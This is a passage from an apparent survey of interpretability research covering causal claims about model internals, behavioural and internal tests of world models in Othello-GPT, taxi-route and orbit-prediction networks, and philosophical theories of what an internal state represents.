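Two further axioms are stricter but informal. Both refer to a hypothetical compiler that turns the program into a network. The weak axiom requires the compiled network to have the same architecture as the network under study, and the strong one also requires the same weights. Palumbo and colleagues tested neither axiom and consider both hard to establish.

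Palumbo and colleagues describe their four axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient, which seems right. The axioms can rule out an explanation that matches the answers but not the steps, as the middle step of the transformer shows. But they don't guarantee that only one explanation will satisfy them.

### Matching a claim to its evidence

*Position* asks researchers to state exactly what they are trying to find out and which answers they can't tell apart with their evidence, rather than look for a test that leaves only one explanation. It begins with three levels of causal question set out by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and applies them to a language model that refuses harmful requests.

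| Level | Question | What the evidence supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go together with refusal? | Refusal is predictable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changes here affect refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new attacks |
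| Counterfactual | The model complied with this harmful request. What change would have made it refuse? | This change would have worked in this run | The same change would work for other requests |

Evidence at one level can't establish a claim at a higher level. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, *Position* found that about half could be read as claiming more than their evidence supports. This estimate depends on how one reads common verbs. For example, the study treats "encodes" as open to a counterfactual reading, but some researchers may mean only that a probe can recover the information. *Position* attributes the gap more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

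Evidence at the right level can still fit several explanations, so *Position* adds identifiability as a separate requirement. Suppose sentiment and topic always change together in the data. No analysis of that data can separate a "sentiment" variable from a "topic" variable, and the researcher should claim only to have found some mixture of the two. Data in which one changes without the other could separate them. How much separation is necessary depends on the purpose. Steering a model may require only a group of directions that together carry a concept, whereas editing a single fact requires finding the individual element.

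The XOR networks show why the extra requirement matters. Researchers can rerun the same input with a changed state, whereas doctors cannot both treat and not treat the same patient. A perfect swap score therefore settles the counterfactual question for every input and swap in the test. But two algorithms got perfect scores on the same network, so their scores don't justify calling either one *the* algorithm.

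Claims about correctness can be sorted in the same way. Once a specification and a reading rule are in place, "This module reports pedestrians correctly" is a claim about association that annotated scenes can test. Testing "The car relies on this report" requires an intervention. "The car would have stopped here if the module had reported the pedestrian" is a counterfactual claim about one scene. None of these claims requires a unique explanation of the whole network.

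## Testing for a hidden state through behaviour in Othello and street navigation

To check whether a module detects pedestrians correctly, a tester has to find the module and read it. A purely behavioural test requires neither step: the tester works out what a system would have to keep track of to do its task, then checks whether the system's answers depend on it. Researchers have developed such tests for networks that predict sequences of moves. Each sequence leads to a definite state, such as a position in a game, which the network never receives as input. Researchers often call a network's internal representation of these states and the rules connecting them its "world model".

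### A board recovered from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves such as "C5", without giving it the rules or the board. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on championship games. The random-game version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time and the championship version's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% before training. Leaving out every training game that began with C5, one of the four possible openings, raised the random-game version's error only to 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain its success.

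Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the board from the activations. A non-linear probe got 1.7% of squares wrong at the best layer, compared with at least 25% for an untrained network. Linear probes always got more than 20% wrong, which suggested that the network stores the board in a non-linear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. A linear probe then got up to 99.6% of squares right, compared with about 75% for the colours. The two sets of labels are equivalent if you know whose turn it is, but a linear map can't translate between them. The same strict requirement, that a linear probe can read the board, therefore led to opposite conclusions depending on which labels were used.

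Both teams also altered the model's activations to change one square of the board, then compared its predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Li and colleagues found an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. Nanda and colleagues got 0.10 errors just by adding a vector to the activations.

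The model may not always need its representation of the board to predict legal moves. In the second half of a game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions, so they suspect that several circuits work in parallel. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) also describes shallow versions of Othello-GPT that represent the board but do not use that representation, much as the Distributor did not use its spare cell.

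### The same state allows the same continuations

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues proposed a test that requires no access to activations. They treat a task as a deterministic finite automaton, a finite set of states with rules that specify which moves each state allows and where each move leads. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, two histories lead to the same state of the smallest automaton for a task exactly when they allow the same continuations.

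This defines the states without reference to any network, though they can be coarser than a person might expect. Two finished Othello games with different winners end in the same state, because neither allows another move. Swapping the colour of every disc and passing the turn to the other player also leaves the state unchanged. The labels "mine" and "yours", which Nanda and colleagues chose, stay the same under this swap, so they fit the states better than the colours do.

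Checking a model's next move often doesn't reveal whether the model tracks the state. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

A bus card makes a smaller example. It holds up to two trips and starts full. "Use" removes one trip, and "fill" restores both. The three states are two, one and zero trips left. "Use" is legal with either one or two trips left, so the next move alone can't separate those states. The continuation "use, use" can, because it is legal only with two. Suppose three models predict which moves are legal:

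| Model | Does it propose only legal moves? | After "use, fill" and "use, use, fill" (both two trips), does it accept the same continuations? | After "use, fill" (two trips) and "use" (one trip), does it accept "use, use" only in the first case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts correctly | yes | yes | yes |
| Allows every move | no | yes | no |
| Adds only one trip per fill | yes | no | yes |

The third model never proposes an illegal move, because it never overestimates the number of trips. But after "use, use, fill" it counts one trip instead of two and wrongly rejects "use, use".

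To score such comparisons, take two histories $s_1$ and $s_2$ that lead to states $q_1$ and $q_2$. Let $L(q)$ be the continuations that the automaton allows from state q, and $L^m(s)$ those that the model accepts after history s. The boundary $B$ contains the continuations that $q_1$ allows and $q_2$ doesn't, each cut off at the first move that makes the difference. The model's own boundary, $B^m$, is the same thing for the continuations it accepts. Then

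$$\text{recall}=\frac{|B\cap (L^m(s_1)\setminus L^m(s_2))|}{|B|},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|B^m\cap (L(q_1)\setminus L(q_2))|}{|B^m|}.$$

Recall is the share of real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. When two trips are compared with one, $B$ contains only "use, use".

The *distinction* test compares histories that lead to different states and reports both precision and recall. The *compression* test compares histories that lead to the same state. Any difference the model makes between these histories is an error, so precision is 1 if it treats them alike and 0 if it doesn't. On the pairs in the table, the model that allows every move scores 1 for compression and 0 for distinction recall, while the model that adds a single trip scores 0 for compression and 1 for distinction recall.

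Trained networks give every move at least a tiny probability. Vafa and colleagues therefore count a continuation as accepted only if each of its moves has a probability above 1%.

### Taxi routes, games and seating plans

Their main experiment used taxi trips in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They turned each trip into an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "N" or "SW". One network learned from the shortest routes, another from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third from random walks. They also tested both versions of Othello-GPT and gave language models puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. In the puzzles, the state is the set of seating plans that the clues still allow.

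| Model | Legal next moves, or puzzles solved | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, simulated traffic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Taxi, random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, random games | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
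| GPT-4, seating puzzles | 1.00 | 0.21 | not measured | 0.56 |

All three taxi networks almost always chose a legal next direction, and linear probes recovered the current intersection in 91% to 99% of cases. Yet even the random-walk network treated histories that led to the same state alike only half the time. The other language models also did much worse on the new measures than on the puzzles. Vafa and colleagues write that none exceeded 40% for compression, although their results include 53% for Qwen 1.5 110B.

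They also drew the street map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk network. Their program added a false street only when real streets could not account for a route. The resulting map had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. To test whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's own error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

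Finally, they forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's move with the legal move it ranked lowest. For the network trained on shortest routes, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66% when they replaced 1% of moves, and to 6% when they replaced 10%. The network trained on random walks still produced valid routes 51% of the time when they replaced 75% of its moves. Championship Othello-GPT went from 100% valid games to 1% when they replaced 10% of its moves, while the version trained on random games never fell below 96%.

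The compression score is severe because a pair of histories fails if the model rejects a single move in any of 30 sampled continuations. If each continuation has 50 moves, independent failures at a rate of about one in 2,000 moves are enough to fail half of all pairs. The score also depends on the threshold. Lowering it from 1% to 0.01% raises the random-walk network's compression from 0.46 in that comparison to 0.79, while distinction recall is still 0.97. A much lower threshold raises compression to 0.99 but cuts recall to 0.11. Vafa and colleagues are right that no threshold gives perfect scores, but how far the scores fall short depends heavily on the threshold. It plays the same role as a reading rule in an internal test, so the tester has to fix it in advance too.

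Probabilities also reflect what is usual, not only what is legal. A network trained on shortest routes can be accurate and still give a legal detour less than 1%. In championship games, earlier moves may reveal how skilled the players are, so an accurate model of expert play could predict different continuations from the same board. Low scores therefore don't prove that these networks lose track of the state. Their behaviour on detours is better evidence, because they produced invalid routes and games.

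### A map inside the taxi network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network and found, for nearly every intersection, a direction in activation space that shows when the taxi is there. Earlier probes had already recovered the taxi's position, so the paper's tests for streets are more informative. They inserted the direction for one intersection, fed in a move, and looked for the intersection whose signal grew most. That intersection was the correct next one for 76.6% of streets, and the correct one was among the top five for 93.3%. A separate linear probe identified the next intersection 89.2% of the time. They call the resulting map "highly faithful". That seems generous when nearly a quarter of the streets fail the first test, but the map is far better than the one drawn from the routes.

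They attribute the bad routes to overlap among thousands of intersection directions that share a small part of the activation space. The signal for the true position weakens when the taxi has made many moves and is still far from its destination, which rarely happens in the training data. The signal for another intersection can then become stronger, and the network makes a move that is legal there but not at the taxi's real position. Removing the competing signals cut the probability on illegal moves by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure. Because the edit relies on knowing the true position, it shows that the later steps work when they receive a clean signal, but not that the network could have cleaned up the signal itself.

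Beckmann and colleagues also examined 146 pairs of histories from the compression test. In every pair, including the 94 that failed, they could read the correct shared intersection from the activations at the end of both histories. The failures arose later, during the continuations. When they moved the destination further away, compression fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although they could still read the correct intersection from both histories in 99.8% of cases. A failed compression test is therefore poor evidence that a network has confused the state where the two histories meet.

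Vafa and colleagues defined recovery of the map as accepting all valid continuations and no others, and the network still fails to meet that definition. They also inferred from its routes that its internal map was incoherent, but the internal evidence counts against this. The network's representation of its position was mostly right, and the errors arose when it had to keep track of that position over a long and unusual route.

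Behavioural measures remain useful for comparing systems. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained transformers on the same random walks with different objectives. The transformer that was also trained to predict its own next internal state (next-latent prediction) produced routes that implied a map closer to the real one.

### New tasks that depend on the state

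Predicting legal moves is a single task, and a network might do it well without being able to use the state for anything else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, therefore tested how networks learn new tasks. A learner's *inductive bias* is its tendency to learn some patterns rather than others when many fit a small dataset. They argue that a network that relies on a certain state should tend to learn patterns that depend on that state.

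For Othello, they gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network further on 100 labelled histories, and recorded its predictions for other histories. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. Let $\phi(x)$ be the state that history x leads to and $\hat m_D(x)$ the network's prediction after training on dataset D. The two measures are

$$\text{R-IB}=\Pr[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)=\phi(x')],$$
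$$\text{D-IB}=1-\Pr[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)\neq\phi(x')].$$

R-IB is high when histories that lead to the same state get the same prediction, and D-IB is high when histories that lead to different states often get different predictions. A network that always predicts 1 gets a perfect R-IB score but fails on D-IB. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

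A transformer first trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for R-IB, about the same as one that learned the labels from scratch (0.71). Its D-IB score was lower, at 0.62 compared with 0.84. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the pretrained transformer groups boards by their legal next moves. As evidence, they found that it was more likely to give two different boards the same prediction when the boards allowed the same next moves. They also trained a Mamba network, which has a different architecture, to output the whole board. Its boards often contained errors but still allowed the right next moves.

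Similarity between the test boards could also explain the D-IB result. All the test histories came from 210 ways of playing ten moves that end in one position, so many of the boards must have been similar. A network that reads the board square by square would tend to give similar boards the same label, which lowers D-IB even though the network relies on the board. Boards with the same legal moves are probably more alike in other ways too. This objection doesn't apply to R-IB, where training on Othello moves brought no improvement.

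### Planets without gravity

In the best-known experiment with this method, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of the orbiting planets. The squared error of its predictions one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeats the last position.

In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. When the researchers trained the network further on simple functions of this state, its predictions depended only weakly on the state. They then trained it on the gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as

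$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Given 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly.

They also trained it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 other systems and used a search program to find formulas that fitted its predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas, including $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't contain the distance. The same program found Newton's law in all five samples when the predictions came from a simple method that had access to the true state. A planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so the network couldn't have inferred the mass from the positions. To allow for this, the researchers included two true force values from each test system in the training data.

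Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. But a single trained network produced all the predictions, so the five formulas more likely mean that no short formula fitted its predictions. The network still failed to learn Newton's law from the examples.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame much of this failure on the experiment's design. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring symbols stand for neighbouring places. A linear probe recovered the coordinates only roughly from the learned vectors for these symbols ($R^2$ of 0.86, where 1 is perfect), and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. A network that can't recover distances accurately is unlikely to compute a force that depends on them.

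Liu and colleagues gave transformers continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs. Given a long history of positions, the transformers formed a Keplerian model, fitting an ellipse to the orbit and continuing it. Given only the most recent positions, they formed representations of Newtonian forces.

Fitting an ellipse is a valid way to predict an orbit, and it doesn't require calculating a force at any step. A network that used this method could fail a test for Newtonian state without making a mistake, as the Distributor does when tested for a+b. Vafa and colleagues partly address this problem by testing Othello networks for a second candidate, the set of legal next moves. They acknowledge that a tester has to propose each candidate in advance.

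### Do the verdicts on Othello conflict?

For the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games, the internal evidence and the 2024 behavioural measures agree. Probes recover the board, edits to the model's internal representation of the board change the predicted moves, and the model almost always treats move sequences that lead to the same state alike.

The championship version seems to be a harder case, because a non-linear probe reached over 90% accuracy on its best layer while the model scored zero for compression. But an error rate of 9.4% per square amounts to about six wrong squares on a 64-square board, enough to change which moves are legal. The probe may have caused some of these errors, and the compression score may partly reflect the habits of expert players. Even so, the two results are compatible with a model that tracks the board only roughly.

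The 2025 results are harder to reconcile with a usable board, although they come from a newly trained network. The inductive bias measures, however, test whether the network uses the board when learning something new from 100 examples. A network could do well on probes and interventions and still fail this test, because further training may lead it to rely on other features of the move list.

The 2025 study also contains evidence that training on moves did teach the transformer something about the board. On the new task of saying which colour has more discs, it reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a transformer trained from scratch. It also did better on two other tasks that depend on the board. These results agree with the internal evidence and suggest that random labels on a few similar boards are an unusually hard test.

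### What behaviour can't locate

Behavioural tests are the easiest to apply across systems with different designs. Vafa and colleagues used the same inductive bias measures on five network designs, including recurrent ones, without having to decide which parts to compare. But these tests only evaluate the system as a whole. The taxi network's bad routes could have come from a wrong map, a wrong position on a correct map, or a faulty choice of move, and researchers had to look inside the network to distinguish these causes.

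A large enough lookup table could pass the 2024 tests without representing the state. An Othello game has at most 60 moves, so a finite table could list every possible history with its legal next moves. Nobody could build such a table, but it would score perfectly on compression and distinction. Two histories that reach the same board would have separate entries, and nothing in the table would represent the board they share.

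The inductive bias measures would detect the table, because a new label written into one entry wouldn't carry over to the other. They therefore come closer to supporting a claim about internal states. But their results depend on both the network and the procedure for training it further. For the Othello transformer, R-IB was 0.86 with 10 labelled examples and 0.58 with 500, so a tester has to choose that procedure in advance too.

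The Myhill–Nerode theorem implies that if two histories allow different continuations, any system that predicts perfectly must retain something that tells them apart. This is a real constraint on a recurrent network, which has to carry everything forward in a memory of fixed size. It is much weaker for a transformer, which has access to the whole list of moves at every step. The theorem doesn't require a system to store equivalent histories in the same way or to hold the state in any particular component.

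## The frog's fly detector and theories of what an internal state represents

A frog flicks its tongue at almost any small dark thing that moves past it. In a pond the thing is usually a fly, but a rolling pellet works too. Some state in the frog's visual system triggers the snap, and philosophers disagree about what that state represents. The answer determines when the frog's detector is in error:

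| What the frog meets | Detector | If it represents "fly" | If it represents "food" | If it represents "small dark moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live fly | fires | right | right | right |
| Edible beetle | fires | wrong | right | right |
| Rolling pellet | fires | wrong | wrong | right |
| Motionless fly | silent | wrong | wrong | right |

The frog behaves the same way whichever answer is true. The tests of Othello-GPT and the taxi network had a similar problem, because researchers had to propose a hidden state before testing for it. A theory of content is supposed to derive what a state represents from facts about the system and its surroundings, without anyone naming the content first.

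The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* distinguishes a state's content from its *target*, the thing it is applied to on a given occasion. If you glimpse crumpled paper blowing down the street and take it for a cat, the target is the paper, the content is "cat", and the error is the mismatch between them. The frog's target is whatever is moving past, and the dispute is about what content the frog's state has.

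### Why a state's causes don't fix its content

On the simplest theory, a state represents whatever causes it. But both flies and pellets cause the frog's state, so its content would be "fly or pellet", and the frog would have been right about the pellet. Anything else that triggered the state would also become part of its content, so the state could never be mistaken. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*, after the "or".

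The problem also arises when you have made no mistake. If a friend's talk about a childhood dog reminds you of your cat, the theory implies that your thought partly represents talk of dogs. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, add that every cause is part of a chain. A dog reflects light, the light forms an image on the retina, and the image triggers the brain state, so causation alone doesn't determine which link the state represents.

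Measuring information instead of causes doesn't help. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) imagine somebody wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. The wearer reaches left for things on the right, yet the visual system carries as much information about where things are as it would without the glasses. Likewise, the two outputs of the driving extractor that swaps pedestrians and red lights carry as much information about the scene as the correct pair would.

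One repair is to say that a state represents only what causes it in good conditions. This can rule out a horse mistaken for a dog in poor light, but not the pellet, because frogs snap at pellets in perfect light too. It would be circular to define good conditions as those in which only flies trigger the detector.

Fodor's own solution is that a state represents flies if pellets trigger it only because flies do, and not vice versa. The frog's detector doesn't meet this condition. Flies trigger it because they are small, dark and moving, so a detector that stopped responding to such things would miss flies too. But if all flies turned white, the detector would still respond to pellets. On Fodor's theory, then, the state represents small dark moving things, and the frog is right about the pellet.

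Fodor's standard consists of facts about what would trigger the state in other circumstances, so we can state it without describing the frog's nerves. But the theory applies only to "intact" perceivers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this requires an account of when a perceiver is working properly. Fodor's defenders can reject a historical account, but they need another.

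### What a state is supposed to indicate

Fred Dretske started from a strict notion of information. A state R *indicates* a condition C if

$$\Pr(C\mid R)=1,$$

given certain background conditions. If only people ring doorbells, a ringing bell indicates that somebody is at the door. If people start making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels ring them, it no longer does. A state that indicates something can't be wrong about it. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out, representation would therefore leave no room for error if it required carrying information in this sense.

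Dretske's solution was that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. Things can fail to perform their functions, as when a damaged pineal gland secretes no melatonin. On the usual view, a part's function is whatever evolution or a similar process selected it for. For Dretske, a state represents C if it was recruited to control some movement because it indicated C. That history sets the standard of correctness, so one can state the standard without knowing how the detector works inside.

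Dretske himself found a difficulty with this. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held above them can draw them up into oxygen-rich water, where they die. The magnets have then indicated wrongly if their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but correctly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. The magnets' history fits both descriptions, because they indicated the sediment by indicating the field.

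He replied that definite content requires an ability to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. If a frog could learn to find flies by sound, then by smell, and so on, the only thing these signs would have in common is the fly. Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, so the list of signs is eventually complete, and the state might represent that list rather than the fly. If a network's weights no longer change after training, its list is already complete when it is deployed.

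The strict definition of indication is also hard to satisfy. Selection can favour a state because it indicates flies only if the state did indicate flies during the period of selection, which means it never gave a false alarm in that time. Few modules in a trained network could meet this condition, unless we attribute every early mistake to abnormal background conditions. Dretske sometimes hinted at a looser notion of indication, but he also argued against loosening it.

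### Food for the tongue, dots for the eye

Ruth Millikan explained what a state represents by looking at the systems that use it, which she called its *consumers*. In the frog, these systems aim the tongue and swallow. In the frog's ancestors, they did their job when the state occurred in the presence of food. On Millikan's theory, the state therefore represents food, and it is in error when a pellet triggers it, even if every nerve is working perfectly.

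Karen Neander determines what a state represents by looking at the system that produces it. On her theory, as Collier summarizes it in *Seeing Past Causes*, a non-conceptual state has content F if and only if its function is to be caused by F. Evolution shaped the frog's visual system to respond to small, dark, moving things, so that is what the state represents. The detector is therefore correct when it fires at a pellet, even though the frog then snaps at something useless. It would be wrong if damage made it fire at a large, still leaf. Egan notes in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science* that Neander's theory is meant only for simple states like this one.

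Both theories base correctness on a history of selection in an environment. Applying them requires knowing which part produces the state and which parts use it, but not how those parts are wired.

The main objection is that this history doesn't determine a single function. The frog's ancestors got food by snapping at small dark moving things, so selection favoured responding to food and also to small dark moving things. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* traces the objection to Fodor in 1990 and cites more than a dozen attempts to answer it. It reports that the consensus seems to be that none succeeds, though it describes Millikan's and Martínez's proposals as the best. In a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Egan similarly wrote that existing informational and functional theories don't pick out content as finely as people assume.

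Millikan can reply that only the presence of food explains why snapping did any good, and Neander that only the visible features explain how the frog's eye and brain pick out prey. Both are right. "Food" suits an explanation of why the detector exists, and "small dark moving thing" suits an explanation of how it works, but the frog's history gives no reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

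Another objection is that these theories make what a state represents depend on its history. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing an exact physical copy of a person. This "Swampman" would behave just like that person, but his brain states would have no history of selection, so on these theories they wouldn't represent anything. Some philosophers accept this result. It is harder to accept for networks, since two networks with identical weights would differ in content if one set of weights came from training and the other from chance.

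### Content from structure

A map represents a town because its lines are arranged like the town's streets. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Robert Cummins and by Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie for theories that base content on such structural correspondences. The taxi network's internal map of Manhattan is a good candidate for this kind of representation.

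This approach explains error well if something else determines the target. If a visitor to Toronto uses a map of Boston, the target is Toronto, but the map's structure fits Boston. Error can also come in degrees, since a map with one missing street is only slightly wrong.

Unlike the functional theories, a structural theory must describe internal structure to specify content, because the structure determines the content. A given structure usually fits many things. The frog's detector has two states, on and off, so its structure matches that of anything with two values. A map of a perfectly square street grid fits the town just as well after a quarter turn. If the analyst may choose any correspondence, this ambiguity leads to the argument that everything implements every computation.

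The usual reply is to count only correspondences that the system evolved or learned to use. Another is to let functions determine the target. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this seems to be Cummins's view, although he is generally critical of such functions in biology. In both replies, part of the standard comes from function rather than structure.

Landau and Keren apply a related criticism to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that large AI models increasingly represent the world alike because they all approximate the same reality. The evidence comes from checking whether two models treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. Two models could agree about which pictures are alike and still both confuse dogs with wolves, so agreement doesn't show what either represents. Landau and Keren also cite a 2026 study which found that chance agreement grows with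 model size. Correcting for this removed much of the reported agreement, though some more local similarities remained.

### Explaining success

Nicholas Shea's theory, varitel semantics, combines these approaches. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, explains it in terms of *task functions*, which are things a system does reliably and that selection or learning has stabilised. A component represents a condition when it carries information about that condition and this helps explain how the system performs the task. A structural correspondence, like that between a map and its territory, can play the same role as this information.

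The frog's task is to feed itself. The link between its state and food explains its success directly, while the link with small dark things helps explain it only because such things are usually food. So this approach seems to favour "food", and it allows that the state was sometimes wrong in the past. Shea's answer to the Swampman objection is also less extreme. The copy's states have no settled content at first, but they can acquire it as he interacts with the world and learns from feedback.

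On this theory, success at the task sets the standard of correctness. One can often describe the task without looking inside the system, for example as "catching food" or "predicting the next word", but one has to look inside to find out which information explains the success.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects to tying representation so closely to success. If he holds his map of Toronto upside down and ignores half its instructions to turn right, he will reliably get lost, but he still has a map. He therefore requires only that a state carries information about a feature, that the system can exploit this information, that doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and that the state helps cause that behaviour.

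The map example is convincing but limited, because the mapmaker had already given the map its content, whereas Shea asks how a state gets content in the first place. Error is also harder to define without reference to success. Yetman's conditions can show that a detector is about red lights, but they don't specify when one of its reports is wrong.

### Three conditions for a network

Harding applies these ideas to language models. In an invented example, BERT labels the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation makes sense only if one of the model's states can be wrong about a word's part of speech. Harding proposes three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property:

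1. *Information*: the pattern carries information about the property.
2. *Use*: the system uses that information to perform its task.
3. *Misrepresentation*: an activation can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property for some input.

She turns these into tests by combining probes with interventions. An experimenter could, for instance, edit the activation for "waltzes" so that it reads as a noun and see whether the verdict on the sentence changes. Williams and colleagues report Harding's argument that one popular way of removing information from activations can't separate the proposed property from others that are correlated with it.

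On her account, an activation is incorrect if it leads the later part of the network to treat the input as having a property that it lacks. This usually makes the output worse. The part that produced the activation may be faulty, or the inputs may have changed while every part still works as it did in training. The frog's response to a pellet is an error of the second kind, which theories like Neander's usually don't count as misrepresentation.

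Harding designed the conditions to work with different theories and calls them building blocks rather than a definition. They test a property someone has already proposed. The correct values come from outside the network, for example from a grammarian, but the network's task determines whether using them counts as success.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that a state's content depends partly on what brings the state about (information) and partly on what the state brings about (use). He thinks information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy, and that use often leaves the content indeterminate. In his view, any theory of content must allow for error, but the possibility of error doesn't itself determine what a state represents. This seems right, since error is possible whether the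 frog's state represents "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing".

Chalmers also argues that interpretability research should look for *propositional attitudes*, such as believing or wanting something to be the case, as well as concepts. This matters for correctness because a concept alone is neither true nor false. A network in which "pedestrian" is active might be representing that there is a pedestrian ahead or that there isn't, and a tester can't mark it right or wrong without knowing which. Chalmers's long-term goal is a "thought log" that lists a system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. He thinks a complete theory of content would help make such a log possible but acknowledges that nobody has one.

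Current methods tend to rely on only part of what such a theory would need. One method locates a language model's "belief" that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris by corrupting the input and testing which internal states restore the answer "Paris". This test provides evidence only about how the model uses those states. Researchers can then edit the model so that it places the tower in Rome, but given the prompt "Rome has a tower called", the edited model doesn't answer "The Eiffel Tower".

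Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, focuses more on who interprets the model's states. He calls the rules that connect these states to the world *bridge principles*, such as the steps that turn a scene into numbers and a score into a prediction. These rules count as part of the system only if they are fixed when the system is deployed, run automatically in normal operation, and contribute to the system's own ability to do its task. Probes that an investigator trains afterwards may be evidence of what information the model carries, but they are not part of its competence.

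This prevents a tester from choosing a favourable translation after seeing the results. It doesn't guarantee that the translation is right, because a designer could attach the name "red light" to the wrong output before deployment. Most networks also never translate their intermediate states into claims. The closest thing they have to a built-in translation is the way later layers respond to those states. That response is fixed and automatic, but it is also part of the internal structure. Freeborn explicitly leaves aside the wider question of what makes a state about something.

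### What "red light" means in the merged detector

The following application to the simplified driving system is this reference's own, since none of these philosophers discusses that system. The merged extractor turns on its "red light" output for either a pedestrian or a red light, while the swapped extractor turns on its "red light" output only for a pedestrian.

| What fixes the content | Merged extractor's "red light" output | Swapped extractor's "red light" output |
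|---|---|---|
| Whatever causes it | anything that turns it on | anything that turns it on |
| Function of indicating (Dretske) | a pedestrian or a red light | a pedestrian |
| Success of what uses it (Millikan) | a reason to stop | a reason to stop, or a pedestrian |
| Function of being caused (Neander) | the visible features of either | the visible features of a pedestrian |
| Structure alone | anything with two values | the same |
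| Explaining success (Shea) | a reason to stop, or a pedestrian or red light | a reason to stop, or a pedestrian |
| The name in the rule | a red light | a red light |

When a pedestrian steps into the road and the light is green, these outputs are clearly wrong only if judged by their name in the rule. The functional theories count them as correct but misnamed, because in training an active output coincided with a good reason to stop.

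Harding's conditions lead to much the same result. If the four combinations of pedestrian and red light are equally common, the merged output carries 0.31 bits of information about red lights, 0.31 about pedestrians and 0.81 about whether either is present. The car uses the output to decide whether to stop, so all three contents are possible if information and use are the only criteria. If the output represents a red light, it is wrong whenever there is only a pedestrian, but this never leads to a wrong decision. The car's performance under the ordinary rule therefore gives no reason to prefer "red light" to the other contents.

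In new situations, whether the output is correct can depend on whether it represents "reason to stop" or "pedestrian or red light". If a fallen tree blocks the road and the output stays off, it is correct as a detector of pedestrians and red lights but wrong as a detector of reasons to stop. The same is true if the output turns on when an ambulance meets a red light in an emergency, because the ambulance may drive on. The frog's fly detector raises the same problem, with "food" in place of "reason to stop" and "small dark moving thing" in place of "pedestrian or red light".

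### Does training set an independent standard?

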